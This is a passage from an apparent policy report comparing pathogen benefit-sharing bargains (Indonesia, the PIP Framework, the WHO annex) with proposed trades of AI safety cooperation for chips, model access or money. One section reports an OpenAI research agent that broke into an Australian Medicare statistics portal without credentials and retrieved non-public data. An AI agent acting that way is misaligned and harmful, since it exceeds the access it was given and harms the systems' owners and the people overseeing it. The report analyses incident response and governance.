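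A country that makes its own vaccine depends less on foreign governments. According to Fidler, the 2007 resolution asked WHO to keep working on converting existing factories, such as those for veterinary vaccines, to make human vaccine. A converted factory might have other products to sell between pandemics. But building and staffing one takes years, and it still needs the virus, the production method and often imported materials. Countries without a factory would also depend on the government that had one, much as they now depend on richer producers.

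### Finding something harder to replace

These remedies raise q but do little about r. The Think Global Health article proposes a reward that companies would find harder to get elsewhere. Manufacturers that joined a voluntary WHO programme would give poorer countries part of their output as they produced it. In return, the manufacturers would get early data and help with clinical trials where the outbreak began. A company can design a vaccine from a sequence within days, but it needs people at risk of infection to test whether the vaccine works.

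The article proposes that every manufacturer should have the sequence as soon as scientists collect it, yet it also presents immediate access as a reward for joining. If everyone has the sequence, the main thing left to offer is help with trials, which loses value once the disease has spread and companies can run trials in many countries.

*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love 2026), written for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, proposes withholding access to markets instead of access to samples. Governments would require a WHO contract from any manufacturer that wants to register or sell a product for the emergency, whether or not it used the shared pathogen. A company can often find another source of virus, but it cannot easily replace a large national market, so the requirement would bring r close to zero for companies that want to sell there.

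Love's market access plan would also not require proof of which country's data led to a product. He argues that nobody could provide that proof, because AI models used in drug design combine information from so many sequences.

But Love concedes that governments could ignore the obligations, and the plan works only if enough countries adopt it. A government would also find it very hard to keep a useful vaccine off the market while its own people were dying. The threat is believable mainly before an emergency, so companies would have to sign before one begins.

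### Indonesia, the influenza contracts and the annex

Other countries feared a pandemic and could not easily replace Indonesia's viruses, so V was high and r was low. Indonesia's problem was q, because nobody made it a credible promise of vaccine. G was probably also high, since Indonesians were among the people most exposed to the virus. The refusal therefore made more sense as an investment in better terms later than as an attempt to sell a particular sample.

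The PIP Framework's contracts are meant to raise q, but some clauses may excuse a company during a pandemic. Those clauses lower q, by an amount that won't be known until a pandemic happens. The framework has also benefited from a fairly low r, because most influenza vaccine makers still need physical viruses.

In the annex talks, the dispute over compulsory contracts is mainly about q, and the one over anonymous downloads is mainly about r. The American agreements also raise r, because they give companies another source. Moon (2026), in *The Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter*, wrote in May that negotiators had spent almost no time discussing these agreements. With the numbers used here, no wording on contracts could save the deal if r were above 0.8.

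In *Beyond frictionless access*, Shao (2026) suggests keeping routine public health work and non-commercial research largely free of conditions, and imposing duties when documented use of a pathogen moves towards a product. This would protect the safety that everyone gains from sharing. But a company that obtained the virus or its sequence outside the system would still owe nothing.

### Fairness, domestic politics and coalitions

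The model shows whether a deal is possible, but not whether it is fair. At r = 0.2, if the parties can change the size of the benefit, any expected value between 4 and 16 could satisfy both sides. A government that urgently needs money may settle for little more than 4. Hampton and colleagues also object that a trade cannot deliver equity, and no choice of numbers in the model can answer that objection.

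Treating the buyer as a single actor also hides its domestic politics. The public suffers most of V, but manufacturers may bear much of K and have a strong reason to lobby against the deal. Davis found that linkage in trade talks worked partly by changing which interest groups mobilised. Pathogen sharing may lack a comparable lobby because its benefits are spread over the whole population. Moon also warns that it would be harder to persuade parliaments to ratify a weak agreement.

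Coalitions can make it harder for a buyer to find another source. According to Health Policy Watch, about 100 low- and middle-income countries want guaranteed access to vaccines, treatments and tests in return for sharing pathogens rapidly. If they all held firm, a buyer would have fewer alternatives, but each country that makes a separate deal gives it another one.

A deal can also harm countries outside it. Conconi describes a trade model by Limão in which a large country lowers its tariffs for a small partner in return for concessions on issues such as labour standards. The large country then has a reason to raise tariffs on everyone else, because that makes its offer to the partner more valuable. A vaccine producer with private pathogen deals could have a similar reason to keep WHO's common pool small, since priority access is worth more when other countries have little vaccine.

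## What are states and researchers proposing to trade in AI bargains?

Researchers have proposed deals in which a country would accept AI safety rules in return for computing power, AI services or money. Governments have mostly kept safety commitments and such benefits separate. At the United Nations, developing countries ask for help with AI, usually without offering safety commitments in exchange. The United States attaches conditions to the advanced chips it lets Gulf states buy, but these mainly concern security.

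The proposals start from an unequal distribution of AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated in the United States and China. These are the main frontier AI states, the countries whose companies develop the most capable models. Other countries still matter to them because someone could misuse or lose control of a powerful system anywhere that has the means to run it.

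### What could frontier states share?

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define AI benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They divide the benefits into three classes:

- **Development resources**, including computing power ("compute"), data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model.
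- **Access to finished systems**, through ordinary applications, through an application programming interface (API) that lets other software use a model on the developer's computers, or through models that anyone can download.
- **Financial proceeds**, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax on them.

A summary of the report by Clare, Manning and Dennis gives some examples. Governments could pool computing power, as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN. Companies could charge less in poorer countries. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally, so its payments would grow with AI profits.

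Price is a barrier for some users. Dennis and colleagues calculate that moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about $18 a month at early 2025 prices. That was about 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But prices were falling quickly, and a discount does not help people who cannot get online. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access.

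The three classes also differ in what happens if the deal breaks down, which matters a great deal if the benefit is given in exchange for a promise.

| What the provider shares | What it can do if the recipient breaks its promise |
|---|---|
| Chips | Stop further deliveries, but not easily recover chips already delivered |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Very little, because the recipient can keep copies |
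| Access through an API | Cut it off at once |
| Money | Stop later payments |

API access gives the recipient the least security because the provider keeps the most control. A ministry that relied on a foreign model to run its tax office or hospitals could lose access in a political dispute.

### Five difficulties

Dennis and colleagues name five difficulties that apply to all three classes. One is that benefit-sharing may be redundant, because AI spreads through the market anyway. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded free language models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. A government whose citizens can already download a good model has little reason to accept inspections in return for one.

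It may also be intractable, since companies would have to give up revenue and governments would have to spend money abroad. Only five of the 31 rich countries in a 2023 count exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. Dennis and colleagues expect potential recipients to doubt new promises from frontier states, partly because international commitments often lack strong enforcement.

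A third difficulty is that sharing may increase the risks it is supposed to reduce. Giving more people access to powerful systems increases the number who could use them for surveillance or to develop weapons. Having more developers at the frontier could also add pressure to skip safety tests.

How sharing affects competition between states depends on what they share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning an AI race is worth 100 to a country that is behind, that racing costs it 15, and that it has a 10% chance of winning. It expects to lose 5 by racing, so it stays out. If another country then shares technology that raises its chance to 20%, it expects to gain 5 and joins the race. A promised payment of 8 for staying out would change its decision again, but only if it trusted the promise. If it thought it had a 50% chance of being paid, the offer would be worth 4, less than the 5 it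 expects from racing, so it would race.

Frontier states may also refuse to share what they consider strategic. The United States, with help from Japan and the Netherlands, restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Dennis and colleagues expect benefit-sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important, so the offers that recipients value most may be the hardest to get.

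The last difficulty is coercion. A frontier state could restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could share generously at first, wait until the recipient depended on its systems, then threaten to withdraw them. Dennis and colleagues point out that a frontier state might see this influence as an advantage of the arrangement.

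These difficulties leave a fairly narrow range of useful offers. Sharing an ordinary chatbot is safe but would secure little cooperation in return. A large supply of advanced chips could secure much more, though handing it over is risky. Monitored access to strong models may fall between the two. Dennis and colleagues describe "structured access", in which users reach a model through an API that limits how far they can change its behaviour. Cloud companies could likewise check that customers were not using shared compute to train high-risk models.

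### What would a recipient owe in return?

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) describes a bargain with duties on both sides. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group of states that regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from spreading. O'Keefe, who previously worked at the AI company OpenAI, takes his title from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

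A poorer country that joined would have to apply common safety standards to any frontier system developed or deployed on its territory and monitor large computing providers. It would also have to help keep high-risk systems, and the means to build them, from non-members. In return, it could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, and cash. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to take the lead in saying which benefits would attract them.

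For a country with no frontier developers, the safety standards might be a small burden at first. The restrictions on non-members could be a larger one, especially if China stayed outside the group and the country bought Chinese technology. O'Keefe leaves open whether the group should admit only democracies, and he warns that it may have to compete with Chinese offers that carry fewer conditions.

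A state that broke the rules would be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. In 2024, the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips. Expulsion would be a weaker penalty if China built its own supply chain.

O'Keefe also worries that a state could collect chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. He concludes that benefits must empower recipients and still be safe if the recipients defect, but nobody has yet shown how to do both. API access is safe if recipients defect, but it gives them little independence.

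He also acknowledges that the plan works best when private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that wanted advanced AI for its own security might regulate its domestic companies leniently, and other members would find it harder to check government projects than private ones.

### Treaties with and without a price

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties and adds a "conditional AI safety treaty", which would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The proposals it reviews would start regulating at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the usual measure of this compute. The highest threshold is 10,000 times the lowest, so the choice would determine how many developers, and in how many countries,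 the treaty covered.

Public AI safety institutes would test models above the threshold during development, and governments would have to halt work on any that the institutes judged unacceptably dangerous. Cloud companies would verify their customers' identities and report how much compute each customer used. Inspectors could visit data centres. A country with little AI industry would therefore owe mainly information and access, along with a promise to stop any dangerous projects on its territory.

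Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining their proposed AI treaty. Under one trade proposal they describe, an international body would certify countries that met safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Their treaty specifies what a poorer country would have to do, but none of the provisions they list obliges anyone to share benefits, leaving the country to negotiate its reward later.

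An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), has a similar imbalance. It would require each party to report evidence of dangerous AI development and of suspected cheating, but its article on benefits requires only that parties "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute them. A government could cite a missing report as a breach, but it would struggle to show that another had failed to collaborate in good faith.

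*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a more explicit exchange. An international "Frontier AI Collaborative" would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. Governments could offer membership and access to the safe technology to countries that agreed to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use.

A footnote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI benefits for poorer countries with the Nagoya Protocol's exchange of benefits for access to genetic resources. It argues that misuse of AI in a poorer country could threaten rich ones, as a biosafety failure there could. On this view, sharing AI benefits would help protect rich countries as well as support development in poorer ones.

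*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The framework, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. A recipient would thus have to help contain them as part of the arrangement. The framework also sets out what countries need to have in place before they can benefit.

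At least one proposal treats safety as a duty rather than something to exchange for benefits. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is modeled partly on the UN climate convention, under which all countries have duties but richer ones carry more of the burden. In such a system, a poor country's duties would depend on its means, whether or not it had received anything yet. The paper also proposes that governments allow controlled flows of compute, algorithms, data and applications to developing countries, following the technology transfer provisions in the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

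### Sharing benefits and sharing power

A payment that would satisfy a country with no AI industry may be far too small for a rival. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other states, distinguishes sharing benefits, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient largely unchanged, from sharing power, which changes that balance, for example by giving another state some control over how the most advanced models are used.

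The more the United States offered, the more it could ask for in return. An ally given monitored access to advanced American models could, in return, take steps at home to stop the spread of AI systems adapted as weapons. A competitor given defensive technology could stop certain high-risk development and promise not to steal model weights. The essay argues that benefits alone might not be enough to persuade China to give up extremely advanced AI altogether, because China would have to worry that the United States would break the agreement once it was too far ahead to catch.

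The essay admits that the boundary between the two is blurred, because a very large payment that the giver cannot take back also gives the recipient power. It therefore lists ways the United States could share technology while keeping its lead. The United States could offer narrow systems for health care or supply chains, or models one to three generations behind its best, and could limit how fast they run. A recipient would notice these limits and might offer less in return.

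To make their promises more believable, the two sides could proceed in small, reversible steps, place valuable assets with a third party until both had complied, or give an international body the power to inspect. But according to the essay, none of these is likely to keep a state to its promises if AI has made it so rich and well defended that it no longer fears penalties.

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) find that the International Atomic Energy Agency and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons both offer help with peaceful technology to encourage states to take part. But O'Keefe notes that some people in poorer countries think the atomic agency's programmes have fallen short of their aims.

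Wasil and colleagues also describe the 2015 agreement in which Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The agency's inspectors reported that Iran initially continued to comply, but it reduced its compliance as the sanctions intensified. A country considering an AI bargain with the United States has reason to ask what would bind the next US government as well as the one making the offer.

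### What developing countries have asked for

Developing countries have pressed for AI capacity mainly through the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus. The United States led one, and China led the other, which focused on capacity-building. Both encouraged help for developing countries, but neither required governments to provide it or made it depend on safety rules.

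In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology. In it, they agreed to start a global dialogue on AI governance and asked the secretary-general to propose ways to fund capacity-building through voluntary contributions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* follows the dialogue from that commitment to the General Assembly resolution that established it.

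The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists four themes for the meeting, including one on bridging AI divides through capacity-building and digital access and another that covered safe AI. Organisers often divide agendas this way for convenience, but the division also made it easier to discuss safety and capacity-building without trading one for the other.

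The written submissions show why a trade might nevertheless be possible. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 of them. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. If the governments that care most about capacity differ from those that care most about safety, each side could give up something it values less in return for something it values more. But the ranking puts all governments in one group, so it does not show how far frontier states and developing countries disagreed.

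South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It warned that developing countries might come to depend on foreign systems, including some trained on their own national data. It asked for an inclusive governance framework that facilitates benefit-sharing, and said that a handful of large economies could not decide the rules alone.

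Civil society groups made a more specific request for a publicly funded "CERN for AI" with a central hub and a network of research centres. CADE reports that it would give researchers and innovators from developing countries access to computing power. That would be a potentially expensive development resource, in Dennis and colleagues' terms, but these groups could not offer any government's cooperation in return.

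Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for greater access for the billions of people whom AI has not reached and said that any future agreement must prioritise safety, especially for children. In that account, he did not suggest making either conditional on the other. The co-chairs' summary likewise lists AI divides, capacity, human rights and international cooperation among the recurring themes.

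### Proposals for the summit in India

The AI Impact Summit, hosted by India in February 2026, was the first held in a developing country since the series of AI summits began in Britain in 2023. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) had suggested what governments could agree on at the summit. Its ideas came from a workshop of experts from richer and poorer countries, so they show what researchers wanted rather than what governments accepted.

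One idea was a public stock of data, models and APIs that would build on India's experience with digital payments. A centre using India's national supercomputers could host models in many languages and train officials and developers from partner countries. Signatories of the summit's declaration would commit to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Open weights are hard to reconcile with a bargain that makes access depend on good behaviour, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied it. The proposal reduces this conflict by prioritising models that need few resources and including safety standards from the start. Small translation or farming models could be suitable public goods even if the most powerful systems stayed behind an API.

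Another proposal is for developing countries to lead a review of how AI helps and harms people after its release. The review would cover problems that researchers have documented poorly in these countries, including disinformation, biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling work. Poorer countries could contribute to safety cooperation in this way even without frontier laboratories. The proposal presents the review as a way to improve policy and investment, not as a source of information to withhold until someone pays.

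### Offers from China and the United States

China has made capacity-building a regular part of its AI diplomacy. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" as one of three fundamental principles. Dennis and colleagues say this commitment includes support for AI infrastructure and access to AI products in low- and middle-income countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China suggested basing in Shanghai.

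In 2024, the United States offered a partnership that pledged $100 million for capacity-building and wider access to AI in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues expect that frontier states could use such commitments to win support for their own approach to AI governance. In return, recipients would align with those states diplomatically, which they can do without adopting any safety standard.

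Competition between the United States and China could help recipients. A country that found American safety conditions too demanding might accept Chinese technology instead, and the United States would have to improve its terms or relax its conditions. But competition would also make it harder to secure strong safety commitments in exchange for benefits, unless the two countries agreed on what recipients should do.

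### Chips in return for security

The clearest government bargains concern advanced chips, because the United States can refuse to license their export. The Biden administration drew up a rule setting different chip export limits for different groups of countries. As the Trump administration prepared to replace it, Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some system of tiers and using chips "as leverage to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states".

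The Carnegie Endowment saw a risk that overly strict chip controls would shut American companies out of foreign markets and that overly loose ones would let smugglers keep supplying China. Leverage depends on avoiding both extremes, because a buyer has no reason to make promises if it can never get chips or can get them freely.

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI partnership in which the Emirates committed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent others from obtaining American technology through the country. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

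These commitments have a narrower purpose than the safety rules that researchers propose. Security measures can stop a rival from stealing or secretly importing chips, but they do not ensure that the buyer will test its own models for dangerous capabilities or stop training a model that fails those tests.

The conditions can also serve American competitive interests. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, advised the US government to keep developing data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook the United States in computing power. It also recommended helping other countries get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier compute. A government that wanted technological independence might consider these applications a poor substitute for chips.

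### Has any state withheld AI safety cooperation?

Indonesia withheld viruses to get better terms. None of the government requests, offers and deals described above involves withholding cooperation on AI safety in the same way. Developing countries at the UN have asked for computing power, training and a share of AI's gains, but these requests don't include a refusal to report incidents, admit inspectors or adopt safety standards until the requests are met.

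In the chip deals, the United States withholds chips until the buyer accepts its security terms, much as O'Keefe would have members withhold them from states that break safety rules. A Gulf government that accepts the US terms is giving assurances to obtain chips, but it has not interrupted existing safety cooperation to force a better offer.

A country might also stay out of an AI safety agreement for reasons other than bargaining. Dennis and colleagues expect some states to avoid international rules because they fear the rules would harm their own AI industries. A case would parallel Indonesia's only if a government withheld cooperation that others wanted and said it would cooperate once it received a particular benefit.

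The public positions described here don't rule out that a government has made such a demand privately, because negotiators rarely publish every offer and governments discuss AI at the UN, at summits and in bilateral talks. They do show that developing countries have openly claimed a share of AI's benefits, and that researchers have suggested compensating countries for safety cooperation before any country was known to have refused it.

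## How far does the pathogen comparison hold for AI?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of AI agreements with the PIP Framework or the Pandemic Agreement. The closest is a footnote on the Nagoya Protocol in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Haydn Belfield suggests there that the counterpart of genetic resources may be the "data commons", the shared pool of data on which developers first train their models. He says the bargaining power of the Global South needs further research. Training data would probably give these countries little leverage, because developers already have copies of much of what they need.

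Other researchers apply ideas from disease control to AI warning and response, but leave open what a country might get for cooperating. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the life of a type of AI incident into six phases, like those of an infectious hazard. An incident type can return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites WHO's health regulations alongside the rules for investigating air accidents. Any comparison of the access-for-benefits bargain has to rely on inference from the separate evidence on pathogens and on AI.

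### What would take the place of the sample?

A country where an AI system causes harm may have evidence that developers and other governments need, much as Indonesia had viruses from its patients. Australia was partly in this position in 2026, after OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that a minister released in parliament.

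Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, by making the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

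The evidence was in two places. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, controlled the server, so it could find the flaw and look for traces of the intrusion. OpenAI had the agent's instructions and its own records of the run. An investigator would want both, since the server could show what the agent did there but not what it was trying to achieve. Other governments could use the Australian evidence to look for similar flaws and intrusions in their own systems.

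However, Australia did not know it had an incident to share. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

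Indonesia was in a much stronger position than Australia. Its doctors collected the specimens, and foreign laboratories needed those specimens to study the viruses. In the Medicare case, a foreign company knew about the incident first and decided when to disclose it. OpenAI told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*) that it was giving the affected organisations technical information for their investigations. Much of the evidence was therefore going from the developer to the state.

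Australia responded with regulation and, as far as is publicly known, did not ask for AI benefits in return for its evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government accepted 18 recommendations in November. One is to consider making AI safety reports mandatory, with a deadline. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes plans for a new regulator. The government kept the review's findings secret, which limits what other countries can learn, but there is no sign that it withheld them to bargain for benefits.

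A trade in incident reports would also need agreement on what to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents. Their deadlines, where they had any, were not comparable. A government that promised to share evidence of "serious" incidents could therefore be promising very little.

Data centre inspection is a closer counterpart to a pathogen sample, because it requires the host state's permission. Belfield describes one method in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds too slowly may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Inspectors could later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

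A state could instead help enforce chip controls by stopping smugglers from moving advanced chips through its territory, or promise not to host AI development that other states consider unsafe. Both have value even if the state has no AI industry, though the promise is worth little if no developer would have gone there anyway.

### How easily could someone else provide it?

Once Zika had reached Puerto Rico, American researchers no longer needed Brazil's samples. Inspections are harder to replace than samples, because inspectors who visit one data centre learn nothing about another in a different country. A frontier state might still get some of the information from companies that own the data centre or supplied its chips. Belfield proposes a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number, which would help governments track chips without the host country's cooperation.

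When one country enforces chip controls by closing a smuggling route, its neighbours' cooperation becomes more valuable because smugglers have fewer routes left. This could help small states, which don't have the same advantage with virus samples because those lose value once a neighbour shares the virus.

Suppose smugglers evade chip controls by moving chips through five countries. A frontier state would pay $100 million to close all five routes but only $20 million to close four, since the smugglers could switch to the fifth. The last country to agree could then demand up to $80 million, so each has a reason to wait, and if all five wait there may be no deal. With pathogens, each country instead has a reason to make its own deal before the others do.

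### Where does the danger start?

When Indonesia's government withheld the H5N1 virus, it controlled something other countries needed, but the virus was also killing Indonesians, who were among the people most at risk. The danger from the most advanced AI mostly starts outside the countries that ask for AI benefits. Belfield thinks governments can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Most countries that ask for benefits host none of these companies, so they have no direct control over the source of the danger.

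This weakens their bargaining position but strengthens their moral claim. Australia suffered an intrusion by an AI agent that a foreign company was testing. A country in that position can reasonably demand a prompt warning and help with repairs without offering anything in return. By contrast, countries that ask for vaccines in return for virus samples usually face outbreaks that nobody abroad caused.

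The difference would shrink if people could download dangerous models, because frontier states would then need help from more governments, including some with no AI developers.

### Could the benefit itself do harm?

In pathogen sharing, the source country usually provides the more dangerous item. Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact* reports scientists' warning that a laboratory can recreate a virus from its published genetic code. The vaccine the country receives in return is safe to give to almost any government.

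In an AI bargain, unlike in pathogen sharing, most of the danger comes from the benefits given in return for cooperation. An inspection report is fairly harmless, although details of an unrepaired security flaw could help attackers. Advanced chips or model weights could help the recipient, or someone who stole them, build the kind of system the agreement was meant to prevent.

The most important difference between the two bargains is the reason for refusing to share. Drug companies may refuse to donate vaccine because it costs them money or other customers want it first, whereas a frontier state might refuse to share chips even if they were free and plentiful.

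### How much is access to a model worth?

Monitored access to a strong model is safer to give than chips or weights, but its value depends on what the recipient could get without a deal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged about four months behind closed ones.

Suppose a new closed model would be worth $3 million a month to a country's public services. If a free model of similar quality appears four months later, a promise of immediate access is worth about $12 million. If the free model takes a year to appear, the promise is worth $36 million. These figures leave out the cost of running the free model, which could be high.

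*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggested offering older models, which would be worth still less. If companies released a new generation every six months, a model one generation old would already be worse than the best free one. The essay did say that the value of older models would depend on how closed American development became. If companies stopped releasing strong open-weight models, or kept their best systems further ahead, promised access would become more valuable.

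Some governments may not need the best model. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, an Australian government advisory told agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and recommended established security measures instead. The advice concerned cyber defence, so it does not show what a frontier model might be worth to a hospital or research laboratory.

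A poorer country may have little use for a free model if it lacks the computers and electricity to run it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) calls for more investment in the infrastructure that runs advanced systems in different parts of the world. Such a country would probably do better to ask for reliable electricity, internet connections and computing capacity than for a few months' lead. But frontier states have more reason to withhold computing capacity than most other benefits.

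Open-weight models therefore reduce the value of the access that frontier states can offer in any bargain, and increase the number of countries whose cooperation those states may need.

### What happens if one side stops cooperating?

A vaccine keeps working after relations with the donor break down, but an AI provider can cut off API access. A ministry could then switch to an open-weight model a few months behind, if it had the hardware and staff to run it.

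AI deals have an advantage in timing over pathogen deals because inspections and access to models, unlike samples and vaccines, can both continue month by month. Each side can therefore respond quickly if the other breaks its promise. This makes AI deals closer to trade deals, where the evidence for linkage is stronger than it is for pathogens.

Recipients may find it harder than providers to leave the arrangement, because losing a model for a month could halt public services, while the provider would have a gap in its knowledge if inspections stopped for that long. Recipients could reduce this risk by keeping a second supplier.

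### Can anyone trace who has benefited?

Evidence from an AI incident resembles a published virus sequence. If Australia described exactly how the agent entered the portal, every developer could use the information to test its own models. Nobody could easily show which later models were safer as a result, so Australia would struggle to claim a share of their profits. Inspections partly avoid this problem because their results go out of date, so the buyer needs new ones.

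Investigators would still need to trace incidents for safety reasons. *Physical AI* (2026) proposes testing global governance by whether someone can investigate an incident across borders without losing track of who was responsible. It calls for compatible event records and reliable ways to identify the model involved. If OpenAI had kept quiet about the Medicare breach, governance would have failed this test, because the Australian government had not noticed the breach.

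The approach in Love's market access plan for vaccines (KEI, 2026) could work for AI. A country could require every developer that sells there to report incidents and pay into a fund, whether or not the developer had used that country's evidence. Australia's planned rules would rely on similar leverage. But a company might leave a small, poor market that tried this alone.

### Companies and states both have to deliver

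The comparison holds most closely where a government can stop a company from keeping its promise. A government can block the export of doses that a vaccine maker has promised, just as it can forbid the sale of chips or model access that an AI company has promised. In both cases, a reliable promise needs a contract with the company and a commitment from its home state.

AI contracts should be easier to arrange than influenza contracts, because a deal on frontier AI might need fewer than ten companies, while WHO has to deal with dozens of influenza manufacturers. But each AI company would have more power to demand special terms. AI also has no counterpart to WHO to hold the contracts. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would promote access and monitor safeguards. Without such a body, countries would have to deal directly with a supplier or its government.

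*Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (Munoz Tellez and Syam, 2026) opposes an annex that binds states but lets companies choose whether to opt in. A government asked to admit inspectors under an AI treaty could raise the same objection if AI companies were free to decide later whether to provide anything.

### Two invented countries

The bargaining model can show how these differences affect a frontier state's deals with two imaginary countries. The first hosts large data centres and could admit inspectors. The second, a low-income country with little computing power, could report incidents, watch for smuggled chips and promise not to host unsafe development. The frontier state offers chips to the first and access to AI models to the second. All the numbers are invented.

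| | Data-centre host | Low-income country |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cooperating, less the country's own safety gain (C − G) | 5 | 1 |
| Value of the offered benefit to the country (B) | 20 | 4 |
| Frontier state's cost of providing it (K) | 8 | 1 |
| Frontier state's loss without the cooperation or a substitute (V) | 30 | 3 |
| Chance of finding a substitute (r) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Most the frontier state would pay | 15 | 0.6 |
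| Chances of delivery (q) that suit both | 0.25 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.6 |

The host gets a good deal because the frontier state would pay up to 15 and the chips cost it only 8, so it can guarantee delivery. But these figures leave out the danger of the chips themselves. If there is a 20% chance that the host will use them for a dangerous project, and the harm to the frontier state would be 60, the expected harm is 12. Adding this to the cost of the chips brings the total to 20, so the frontier state would accept a q of at most 0.75 and could no longer guarantee delivery.

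The frontier state could restore the guarantee with a safer offer, such as monitored computing capacity that the host can use to run models but not to train them. If this capacity is worth 12 to the host and costs the frontier state 10, both sides would accept any q from about 0.42 to 1. The capacity is worth less to the host than the chips would be, but the host can rely on getting it.

A rival supplier would change the result. Suppose another country offers the host chips worth 14 without inspections, and the host must commit to one supplier in advance. To match that offer, the frontier state's promise of chips must be at least 95% reliable (20q − 5 ≥ 14). With the danger included, the frontier state would accept at most 75% reliability, so there is no deal. Offering monitored capacity fails too, since it is worth only 12 to the host even before subtracting the burden of inspections.

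The low-income country can get only a small deal. Providing access to models costs the frontier state little, so an exchange is possible even though the frontier state gains little from the country's cooperation. Suppose the country asks instead for the benefit it most needs, a computing centre worth 20 that would cost the frontier state 15. The frontier state would accept a q of at most 0.04, but the country needs at least 0.05, so they cannot agree.

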